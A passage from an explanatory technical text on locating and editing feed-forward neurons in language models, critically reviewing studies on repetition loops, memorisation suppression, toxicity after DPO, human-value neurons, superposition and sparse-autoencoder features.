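Removing a neuron isn't enough to show that it supports an answer, because the answer also becomes less likely if the removal disrupts the model in general. Amplifying the neuron helps, because general disruption would rarely make a correct answer more likely. The 31% increase from amplification in Dai and colleagues' experiment is therefore at least as informative as the 29% decrease from removal. But doubling a coefficient can also push the model into an unusual state, so the absence of an increase is only weak evidence that a neuron doesn't support the answer.

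Tests of unrelated behaviour should include cases close to the target as well as general benchmarks. An edit that removes a model's ability to recall one country's capital might leave its arithmetic intact but damage its recall of every other capital.

Finally, one should remove the vectors both separately and together, because their combined effect can be larger than their separate effects suggest. For example, each of the neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" seems unimportant alone. The cultural neurons show the same pattern to a lesser degree. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their selection in Gemma 3 12B with questions about etiquette, only 1,347 of the original 8,087 neurons were selected again. Removing those 1,347 lowered the score on the cultural questions by 9.0 points, and removing the other 6,740 lowered it by 12.8. Removing all 8,087 lowered it by 26.3, about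 a fifth more than the two losses added together.

### Repetition loops: when one neuron was not enough

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran many of these checks on an easily recognised failure. When Google's Gemma 4 models list many facts, they sometimes get stuck repeating an entry. Asked for all 88 constellations, the small E2B model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry.

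They ranked neurons by coefficient × gradient, using the log-probability of the repeated token as the target score, and tested edits on eight prompts. Without edits, E2B looped in 13 of 128 attempts. Zeroing the value vectors of the three neurons that most promoted the loop reduced this to 4, in which the model repeated other constellations. Reversing the sign of one of those value vectors eliminated the loops.

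The one-neuron edit had a perfect score on the prompts used to select it, but on new prompts and random seeds it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 attempts. It prevented five loops and caused three new ones. The model also finished its answer within the length limit 81 times instead of 90. Editing a second neuron as well reduced loops from 6 to 1, but again only 81 answers finished, and the lists were shorter.

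The evidence was stronger for the larger E4B model. Removing three neurons reduced loops on new prompts from 18 to 2 in 96 attempts. This edit did better than all five random edits with the same number of neurons in the same layer, both with and without the model's "thinking" mode. E2B's two-neuron edit did better than all five of its random edits only without thinking. With thinking, four of the five did at least as well as the chosen edit. The random neurons were not matched for activity. Every loop in the new tests came from one of four reworded prompts, so it is unclear how well the edits would work on other tasks.

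The rankings were unstable. In E4B, neuron rankings from two recordings of a loop on the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.06, and their top-100 lists shared only about 10% of their neurons. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use attribution to find candidates and full answers to choose between them.

A strong effect on one token also did not identify the best place to edit. In an E2B loop, the repeated token had a probability of 0.99997. Removing the feed-forward layer's output lowered this to 0.017 at layer 13 and to 0.002 at layer 15, but removing neurons at layer 15 only made the model settle on another constellation. The successful one-neuron edit was at layer 10, where removing the neuron changed the token's probability by less than 0.0001. A target score based on one token would miss such a neuron. Lazaridis and colleagues think its influence builds up over hundreds of tokens.

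With the 31B model, they also compared rules for combining rankings from two prompts, one about the television series *Firefly* and one about *The Wire*. The table shows each rule's best result on the selection prompts.

| Neurons removed | Number | Loops in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 |
| Those near the top of both rankings | 10–33 | 9–11 |
| The top 200 from either ranking | 367 | 6 |
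| The top of the *Wire* ranking | 1,000 | 4 |
| The highest sums of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| The highest single scores on either prompt | 1,000 | 1 |
| The top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* | 1,062 | 0 |

Keeping only the neurons shared across prompts, as Dai and colleagues did, worked worst here. Lazaridis and colleagues point out that the prompts led to different repeated answers, often "The Message" for *Firefly* and "The Detail" for *The Wire*, so a shared list would omit neurons that sustain only one of them. Requiring shared neurons makes more sense for paraphrases of a fact, which have the same answer. The shared lists were also far shorter than the others, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the rule and how much from the number of neurons.

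### Rewriting a value vector instead of removing it

In E2B, reversing a value vector worked better than removing it because the reversed neuron opposed the loop, whereas removal left other neurons to continue it. But both interventions change the neuron's effect on every token. Suppose a neuron helps a model reproduce a memorised sentence by adding to the logit of "wife", and also helps it predict "husband" and "marriage" in other texts. Setting the neuron's coefficient to zero removes all of this help. Changing the value vector so that it no longer favours "wife" could preserve most of the help with other words.

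Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Their method, OVE, tries to change a value vector's score for one token $t$ by an amount $\delta$ and leave its scores for all other tokens alone. Let $U$ be the output embedding matrix, with columns $u_w$, and let $e_t$ be a list with 1 for token $t$ and 0 for every other token. The edit is the least-squares solution

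$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{z} \lVert U^\top z - \delta\, e_t \rVert^2 = \delta\,(UU^\top)^{-1} u_t.$$

An exact solution is generally impossible. In OLMo-7B, a value vector has 4,096 entries but $U$ has 50,304 columns, so changing one token's score also changes others. The fraction of the requested change that the edit achieves is

$$c_t = u_t^\top (UU^\top)^{-1} u_t.$$

Over all columns, these fractions add up to the rank of $U$, which is at most 4,096, so they average about 8%. Hakimi and colleagues compensate by requesting a score 20 times as large as the original, with its sign set so that the neuron opposes the token. If the neuron originally supported the token, the edit multiplies its direct contribution by $1 - 21c_t$. With $c_t = 0.02$, the contribution falls to 58% of its original size. With $c_t = 0.2$, it becomes negative, with 3.2 times its original magnitude.

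OVE chooses what to edit without using gradients. It selects up to five layers whose outputs favour the token most strongly relative to their own top token. In each layer, it picks the five neurons whose contributions lie closest to the residual stream after the layer, then keeps only those whose vocabulary projections place the token among the 50 highest or lowest. A version called OVE-MA considers several positions in the memorised text and starts with the one expected to give the most suppression for the smallest change in the weights.

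For the main test, Hakimi and colleagues searched OLMo-7B's training data for passages that the model appeared to have memorised. Of 6,831 candidates, the model closely reproduced 634 when given only the preceding text. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations with different decoding methods and counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched the original. An update is one change to one value vector.

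| Intervention | Average updates per passage | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| OVE at one position | 2.8 | 63.6% |
| Setting the same value vectors to zero | 2.8 | 86.9% |
| OVE-MA, at most 5 updates | 5.0 | 24.5% |
| Setting the same value vectors to zero | 5.0 | 71.9% |
| The OVE edit on random neurons | 5.0 | 100% |
| OVE-MA, at most 20 updates | 19.4 | 2.1% |
| REVS, an earlier method that edits value vectors | 376 | 32.0% |

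Rewriting clearly suppressed the passages better than removing the same vectors did. This doesn't establish that rewriting is more precise, because removal only stops a neuron from promoting the token, while OVE often makes the neuron suppress it.

With at most five updates, OVE-MA changed accuracy on three standard tasks by less than 0.4 points. But in other texts where the target token was the right continuation, it damaged 19.3% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 4.1% for REVS. With 20 updates, OVE-MA damaged 53.3%. The edit stays in the weights, so it can suppress the token wherever the neuron is active, including where the token is correct.

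Damage also accumulated when Hakimi and colleagues kept the edits for many passages. After 50 passages with at most five updates each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, the average increase was 53, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. With REVS, the average increase after 100 passages was 2.1. OVE-MA suppressed passages better than REVS only in OLMo-7B, the model on which they had developed it. In the three other models they tested, REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

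## Toxicity and human values traced to value vectors

A model can insult someone, or put ambition before friendship, in many different words. So, unlike a memorised passage, toxicity and human values have no definite next token whose log-probability can serve as the target score. For these behaviours, researchers have mostly chosen value vectors by reading them or by comparing them with a direction learned by a classifier. They then edit the neurons and have a second model grade the resulting text.

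### Switching on polite vectors

In their 2022 study, Geva and colleagues tested the ten GPT-2 value vectors they had picked for promoting words such as "safe" and "thank". They set the ten coefficients to 3, a high value for this model, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. An automatic classifier judged 30.8% of the 20-token continuations toxic, down from 58.5% without the change. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the share only to 46.9%. Raising the coefficients also worsened perplexity, from 21.7 to 25.3.

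Geva and colleagues also tried ten vectors chosen at random from those whose top 30 tokens the classifier had rated as clearly non-toxic. With the same coefficient of 3, the toxic share was still 52.7%, so promoting harmless words was not enough. The vectors had to promote something close to politeness or safety.

But this experiment doesn't show which neurons cause GPT-2's toxicity. Fixing ten coefficients at 3 adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text is about. Without this intervention, GPT-2 may make little use of these neurons when it writes politely, and its toxic text may come from entirely different neurons.

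### Toxic vectors and preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the vectors that promote toxic text. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a dot product with a learned vector $W$. The probe took as input GPT-2 Medium's residual stream near the output, averaged over the tokens of a comment. They used 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity, and the probe correctly classified 94% of the tenth they held out for validation.

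They then compared $W$ with each of the model's 98,304 value vectors by cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors) and kept the 128 closest. This resembles vocabulary projection, with $W$ in place of a token's column in the output embedding matrix. Some of the chosen vectors favour swear words, and another favours "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To test whether these directions affect toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one of them from the final residual stream while the model generated text. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting $W$ lowered it to 0.245. After the prompt "Holy", the model's top prediction changed from a swear word to "Cow". They subtracted the same amount whether or not the neuron was active, so this wasn't an ablation of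 the neuron.

Next, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to make a model favour some answers over others. Each training example consists of a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. With $\pi$ for the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ for those of the original model, the loss is

$$L = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid w)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid w)}\right).$$

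The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than it was in the original model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. They generated the harmless continuations with GPT-2 as normal and the toxic ones by steering it with the probe. The training data therefore depended on the same direction they had used to choose the vectors, which may make those vectors look more central to DPO than they would if people had written the toxic text.

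After training, the toxicity score was 0.208. The parameters had barely changed. The toxic key and value vectors, like the rest of the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, but the toxic neurons' average coefficients had fallen.

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to an offset $\Delta x$, a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream. A toxic neuron with key vector $k$ now receives $(x + \Delta x)\cdot k$ instead of $x \cdot k$, and the offset moves the stream out of the region where this product is large. They looked for the offset's source in the value vectors of earlier layers and were surprised to find that most of these had moved in the opposite direction.

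The signs of the coefficients explain how value vectors can move against the offset while the layer's output moves along it. If training changes a value vector by $\Delta v_i$ and its coefficient $m_i$ stays the same, the output changes by $m_i\,\Delta v_i$. GPT-2 has ungated GELU layers, so its inactive neurons have small negative coefficients, which reverse the direction of the change. Each contribution is tiny, but there are many of them. If 50,000 neurons had coefficients of −0.1 and each value vector had moved by 0.001 against the offset, they would add 5 units along it.

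As a final test, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by 10. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no worsening of perplexity. The trained model therefore still contains vectors that can make it toxic. But multiplying the keys does more than undo the training. For example, raising the input to GELU from 0.5 to 5 raises the coefficient from 0.35 to 5, making it about 14 times as large. Seven strongly activated neurons are enough to produce toxic text, but this doesn't establish how much of the original toxicity came from them.

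### How much the toxic vectors explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, in which case quieting only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. They used GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they took the 256 value vectors closest to a toxicity probe and set their coefficients to the averages from the DPO-trained version. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. An early version of the study, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), put the toxic neurons' share at 31.8%, but it measured changes along the probe's direction rather than in the text.

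To account for the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution along the probe, $m_i\,(v_i \cdot W)$, before and after DPO. This contribution fell for 52–58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the others, so much of the change cancelled out. They sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards the probe ("toxic") or away from it ("anti-toxic") and whether the original coefficient is positive or negative. The table shows the share of DPO's effect, calculated from their toxicity scores, that they reproduced by replacing the coefficients of different sets of neurons.

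| Neurons whose coefficients they replaced | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 closest to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toxic vectors with positive coefficients | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| These plus anti-toxic vectors with negative coefficients | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because two signs allow only four combinations, so the four groups together are all the neurons that moved in the helpful direction. Leaving out those that moved the other way probably explains why the result exceeds 100% in two models. The second and third rows are more informative. In GPT-2, two of the groups reproduce almost the entire effect. In Llama, about 61,000 toxic vectors with positive coefficients achieve no more than the 256 closest to the probe, and most of the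 effect appears only with the last two groups.

Yang and colleagues describe the replacement as setting each coefficient to an average over prompts and tokens. Holding half of a model's neurons constant would normally ruin its text, but perplexity hardly changed, so they may instead have shifted each coefficient by the average difference.

Both studies find that DPO spreads small changes over the whole network, but they disagree about what those changes do. In Lee and colleagues' account, the changes lower the coefficients of the toxic neurons, which would otherwise produce the toxic words. Replacing only those coefficients isolates this effect, and the results suggest that it contributes only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. It matters most in GPT-2 Medium, the one model that Lee and colleagues studied. In the newer models, most of the reduction must come from other effects of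 DPO's changes.

### Negative coefficients

Yang and colleagues found that over 87% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons have negative average coefficients, as do almost exactly half of the neurons in each of the three larger models. They attribute this to activation functions that dip below zero. That is a good explanation for GPT-2, where most neurons are inactive at any given time. But the larger models have gated layers, where the sign also depends on the up factor. If the up factor is about equally likely to be positive or negative, one would expect half of the neurons to have negative averages with any gate function.

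An anti-toxic vector with a negative coefficient pushes the model towards toxicity, and DPO can reduce that push by bringing the coefficient closer to zero. In GPT-2, 51% of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO were of this kind. A search for vectors that point towards the probe misses all of them.

The same search also finds vectors that point in the toxic direction but seldom promote toxicity. Of the 100 value vectors in GPT-2 closest to the probe, most have weakly negative average coefficients, both before and after DPO, so on average they slightly reduce toxicity. Some may still matter for particular words, because a neuron with a negative average can be strongly positive at a few tokens.

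### What similarity to a probe leaves out

Cosine similarity measures how much a neuron would contribute along the probe's direction per unit of coefficient and length. It doesn't measure how active the neuron is or how many other neurons make small contributions. In GPT-2's 1,024 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.025 on average, ignoring the sign. Suppose the 256 closest vectors have a cosine of 0.3 and all the others 0.025, and that training changes every neuron's contribution in the helpful direction, in proportion to its cosine. The 256 would then supply $256 \times 0.3 \approx 77$ units and the others $98{,}048 \times 0.025 \approx 2{,}450$, so the best-aligned vectors would provide only 3% of the total.

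Many changes went in the wrong direction, and a neuron's similarity to the probe was a poor predictor of whether it had changed. Across the four models, Yang and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.004 between a neuron's cosine similarity with the probe and the change in its coefficient.

They also imitated DPO without training, by changing neurons' coefficients by 1% in whichever direction reduced the contribution along the probe. Doing this for the 55% of neurons that ranked highest by cosine lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as with DPO. Choosing the 55% with the smallest coefficients instead gave 0.258. The choice of neurons mattered more in Gemma, where the score was 0.216 when they were chosen by cosine and 0.330 when they were chosen by smallest coefficient. Most of the effect in Llama therefore required only knowing from the probe whether to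 raise or lower each neuron's coefficient.

A single probe may also be too simple a description of toxicity. From the 128 vectors in GPT-2 most aligned with toxicity, Yang and colleagues extracted three directions, corresponding roughly to swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of the model's value vectors point towards at least one of these directions and away from another, and took this as a reason to keep the single probe. But a vector that pointed towards or away from each direction at random would do this 75% of the time, so the figure is what one would expect if most value vectors had no particular relation to toxicity.

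There is less evidence from outside these experiments. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from trying to remove toxicity with a method similar to RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted text. The study then used an objective covering several layers, on the grounds that toxicity is distributed among them.

### Human values: opposed descriptions

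Research on human values in language models often relies on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed a survey in which people rate principles such as freedom, obedience and wealth as guides for their lives. The survey groups these principles into four broad dimensions: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature), conservation (tradition and security) and self-enhancement (success and power).

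Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, used these dimensions to build a method called ValueLocate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped them write 640 descriptions of people who hold a human value or its opposite, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. The model under study reads a description, receives an instruction to adopt that person's outlook, and answers a question. For each neuron, ValueLocate adds up the coefficients over the tokens and records whether the total is positive. The neuron's score is

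$$\delta_i = p_i^{+} - p_i^{-},$$

where $p_i^{+}$ is the share of prompts with a positive total when the description expresses the human value, and $p_i^{-}$ is the share when it expresses the opposite. Neurons with a difference of more than three percentage points count as related to the human value or to its opposite, depending on the sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were less than 0.4% of neurons, with most of them around layer 15.

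Contrasting opposite descriptions is better than ranking neurons by coefficient size, because it excludes neurons that are active in any text about people and choices. But the score doesn't use the value vector, so it detects neurons that respond differently to the two descriptions regardless of what those neurons output. Some may be responding to the descriptions' subject matter. Su and colleagues reduced this risk by asking GPT-4o to avoid naming the human values in the descriptions, but a description of an adventurous person will still mention different things from a description of a cautious one.

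To strengthen a human value, ValueLocate multiplies the coefficients of that value's neurons by $1 + \gamma\,\delta_i$, with $\gamma = 2$ in the main tests, and sets any positive coefficient of an opposing neuron to zero. A neuron whose difference $\delta_i$ is five percentage points becomes only 10% stronger, so much of the effect may come from switching off the opposing neurons. To weaken the value, ValueLocate swaps the roles of the two groups.

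A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the human value. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per dimension. It also includes results for neurons that Su and colleagues chose with Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability method.

| Dimension | ValueLocate: strengthened | ValueLocate: weakened | Log-probability method: strengthened | Log-probability method: weakened |
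|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 4.20 | 2.40 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 3.82 | 1.42 |

The edits clearly change what the model writes, and editing equal numbers of random neurons had no substantial effect, although Su and colleagues don't report matching them by layer or activity. The comparison between methods gives less support to the idea of a special set of neurons, because the neurons found by the log-probability method, which was designed for facts, moved the scores 70–83% as much. Su and colleagues also took the 100 questions from the same collection they used to find neurons, and don't say whether they kept these questions separate. Results on two existing collections were similar.

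These tests don't establish that the value vectors carry a human value. The grade measures how strongly a theme appears in an answer, so a neuron that makes the model talk about family and custom could raise the conservation score without affecting how the model weighs tradition against anything else. The test prompt also tells the model to imagine that it is a real person, so the edits may change which character it plays. Evidence of a human value would have to include the model's choices in tasks that don't ask for its opinion.

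### NeVA: steering one human value at a time

*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to probes. Its method, NeVA, covers ten narrower human values from Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, hedonism and benevolence. For each value, NeVA trains a probe at every layer on 70 pairs of contrasting texts and keeps only probes with at least 95% accuracy on the remaining 30 pairs. In Llama 3 8B, it uses layers 11 to 26. It computes the cosine $s_i$ between each value vector and its layer's probe, and selects the 3% of neurons with the largest absolute cosines. This gives about 430 neurons per layer and up to 6,900 in total, many more than the word "sparse" suggests.

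Unlike a plain list of aligned vectors, NeVA takes the sign of the coefficient into account. It replaces each selected coefficient by

$$m_i' = m_i\,\bigl(1 + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)\bigr).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a contribution that supports the target human value becomes 1.9 times as large, and one that opposes it shrinks to a tenth of its size. An aligned neuron with a negative coefficient opposes the value, so a coefficient of −0.5 becomes −0.05 instead of being amplified.

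The formula also shows how close NeVA is to ordinary steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Subtracting the original contribution from the edited one leaves

$$(m_i' - m_i)\,v_i = \beta\,|m_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)\,v_i.$$

The change NeVA adds through each edited neuron never has a negative dot product with the probe, so every edited neuron pushes the residual stream towards the probe. NeVA builds this push from existing value vectors and makes it larger where the neurons are more active. Its success is therefore good evidence that the probe's direction affects the answers, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses these particular neurons to express a human value.

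The main measure is the share of 100 answers that GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, classifies as favouring the target human value. For the value of achievement in Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 6% to 52%, while ConVA, an earlier steering method, reached 28%. Selecting 5% of neurons instead of 3% raised the share to 64% but lowered the share of fluent answers from 98% to 93%. Selecting random neurons instead left the model's behaviour close to the original. The average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.7% to 64.1%, the same as with ConVA.

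Yang, Wang and colleagues also measured what they call leakage, an unintended increase in other human values. Steering towards achievement raises the achievement share by 46 points. If steering towards power raised it by 18 points, from 6% to 24%, the leakage ratio would be 18/46, or 0.39. Averaged over all pairs, the ratio was 0.40 for NeVA and 0.67 for ConVA. NeVA's leakage was also more concentrated among related human values, where Schwartz's theory predicts it.

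The lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer side effects, because a method that steers more strongly has a larger denominator. For achievement, ConVA's own gain is only 22 points. At the average ratios, leakage into achievement would be about 15 points with ConVA and 18 with NeVA. The ratio also counts decreases as zero, so it doesn't show when an edit promotes one human value by suppressing another.

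A more basic problem with the grading is that GPT-4.1-mini was told to fail any answer that showed any sign of weighing pros and cons. Chat models often answer dilemmas that way, which may be why the original share for achievement was only 6%. An edit could therefore raise the score just by making the model more decisive. The published examples also tend to propose the option that fits the human value, so a model could pass them by simply agreeing. For example, "Should David help his friend move" tests benevolence.

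Decisiveness and agreement can't fully explain the results, because either would raise the scores for all ten human values, and the leakage between values is only partial. The probes seem to capture the right subject matter. The hedonism probe promotes "Spa" and "relaxation", and the conformity probe promotes "compliance". But a direction that makes the model speak well of relaxation would promote the same kind of words as one that makes it rank pleasure above other goals. Rewording the questions so that disagreeing is the answer that fits the value would at least rule out agreement as an explanation.

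## Concepts spread over many value vectors

NeVA changed up to 6,900 neurons to promote one human value, which suggests that a single value vector may be too small a unit for some concepts. Under superposition, a model has more concepts than neurons, so it must represent some of them as combinations of value vectors. A ranking that scores vectors one at a time can therefore mislead even if every score is correct.

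### Three concepts from two neurons

In a small example, a layer's output has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. Their columns in the output embedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Monday", (0, 1) for "guitar" and (0, −1) for "invoice". Two neurons have the value vectors $v_1 = (1, 3)$ and $v_2 = (1, -3)$, and each neuron's coefficient is either 0 or 1.

If only the first neuron is active, "guitar" has the highest logit, 3. If only the second is active, "invoice" does. If both are active, the output is (2, 0), which gives "Monday" a logit of 2 and the others 0. Two neurons therefore write three concepts, though neither writes "Monday" as its main concept. This works as long as the model seldom has to write "guitar" and "invoice" at the same time.

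Now we add a third neuron with $v_3 = (1.5, 0)$ and make all three active. The table shows how removing some of the vectors affects "Monday".

| Removed | Logit of "Monday" | Highest other logit | Probability of "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 0 | 94% |
| $v_3$ | 2.0 | 0 | 79% |
| $v_1$ | 2.5 | 3 | 38% |
| $v_2$ | 2.5 | 3 | 38% |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 1.5 | 0 | 69% |

Direct logit contribution ranks $v_3$ first, with 1.5, although $v_1$ and $v_2$ together contribute 2. Someone reading the vocabulary projections would label $v_1$ "guitar" and $v_2$ "invoice" and probably leave both out. Ablating one vector at a time ranks these two first but exaggerates their importance. Removing $v_1$ alone leaves the invoice component of $v_2$ uncancelled, so most of the damage has little to do with Monday, and removing both does less harm than removing only one.

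### Why single neurons still matter

The layer has no coefficient for "Monday". Its activation function works on each neuron separately, so the layer can write "Monday" strongly only by activating both neurons. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) describes the weights as holding all of a layer's output features in superposition, and the elementwise nonlinearity as selecting among them. Any account of what determines the layer's output therefore has to include neurons, even if the concepts are combinations of value vectors. This may partly explain why Arora and colleagues could find small circuits made of neurons.

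Whether neurons are also good units for a human reader is an empirical question. The main alternative is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_f a_f\, d_f.$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, and $d_f$ is its learned direction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and few active features. There are usually more features than coordinates in $x$, so "Monday" could have its own feature. A transcoder is similar but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input.

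The SAE's formula has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with $a_f$ as the coefficient and $d_f$ as the value vector. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ran the original neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They tested two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons, while the SAE has about 16,000 features. For the column on the ten most active neurons, they kept only those neurons' coefficients at each token and set the rest to zero.

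| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer output's variance reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from a written description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
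| Separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer very limited advantages. The last column makes this less convincing, because an untrained model, which has learned no concepts, already scores 0.679 on written descriptions. The SAE scores 0.10 above that baseline, and the neurons score 0.03 above it. The ten most active neurons improve on the baseline by nearly as much as the SAE, but they reproduce only 16% of the output's variance, so the part of the layer that is easy to describe accounts for little of its output. The neurons' perfect score on splitting also means little, because the untrained model scores almost as well.

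In another test, the researchers tried to change one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital, by editing SAE features or neurons. The edits succeeded only 0.2% of the time with SAE features and 1.2% with neurons.

One of the researchers also read the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons and 50 SAE features, without knowing which were which. Eight neurons and nine SAE features responded to a recognisable concept, while 36 neurons and 35 SAE features had no clear pattern. With one reader and samples this small, a moderate difference could go unnoticed. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that SAE features are generally easy to understand.

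### The case for and against learned features

The best argument for learned features is that a single feature can represent a combination of neurons. The SAE scored about four times as high as the neurons on the test of correlated concepts, which fits this argument. However, Ye and colleagues warn that scores on this test are highly unstable.

One argument against SAE features is that they reconstruct the layer's output imperfectly. The SAE in the table misses 30% of the variance in that output, and the one for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B misses 41%. An attribution to SAE features leaves out any effect the missing part has on the model's behaviour.

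SAEs also tend to split features as they grow, so a broad feature, such as one for words starting with "S", can become several narrow ones. The number of features that a behaviour depends on is therefore partly a result of the SAE's size.

The features also may not belong to the model. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's value vectors with the 16,384 directions a transcoder learned for the same layer. Of these directions, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every value vector, and only 3% closely matched one, with a similarity above 0.9. Similarity to single vectors can't show whether the unmatched directions are real combinations of value vectors, as "Monday" is in the example, or artefacts of the transcoder.

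### PISCES: editing features inside value vectors

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use learned features to edit value vectors. An SAE trained on a layer's outputs should also be able to break down its value vectors, they argue, because the outputs are sums of those vectors. Their method, PISCES, has four steps:

1. Project every SAE feature to the vocabulary and keep those whose top or bottom tokens match the concept. A person then checks the list.
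2. Run each value vector $v_i$ through the encoder to get its activation $m_f^i$ for each chosen feature $f$. Let $\hat{m}_f$ be the largest such activation over all the value vectors.
3. Select every value vector with $m_f^i \geq \tau\,\hat{m}_f$ for at least one chosen feature, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. In the selected vectors, replace those activations with $-\mu\,\hat{m}_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. Then decode the result and put it in place of the original vector.

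Suppose a feature for Harry Potter has a maximum activation of 10, with $\tau = 0.4$ and $\mu = 1$. PISCES would select a value vector that activates the feature at 6 and change that activation to −10. Like OVE, the method makes the vector oppose the concept rather than just stop promoting it. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because each reconstruction adds a small error.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with RMU, with ELM (which trains a small add-on to the weights) and with two fact-editing methods, trying 100 settings for each. The table gives scores as percentages of the original model's. "After relearning" means after the researchers trained the model further on text about the concept, with the answers to the test questions removed.

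| | Gemma: PISCES | Gemma: RMU | Gemma: ELM | Llama: PISCES | Llama: RMU | Llama: ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the concept | 14.3% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Questions about similar topics | 84.1% | 77.2% | 53.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 97.2% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| The concept after relearning | 51.5% | 79.4% | 85.4% | 65.4% | 93.2% | 103.1% |

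In Llama, PISCES and RMU perform about equally well except in relearning, where PISCES is clearly better. But if training on text without the answers restores at least half of the original accuracy, much of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

The results also depended on the SAE. PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. The more features PISCES had to edit, the lower the model's general knowledge score tended to be, probably because the reconstruction errors added up.

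### Groups of neurons that act together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for combinations in the coefficients themselves. They run the model on a set of texts and collect a layer's coefficients in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then find two smaller matrices such that

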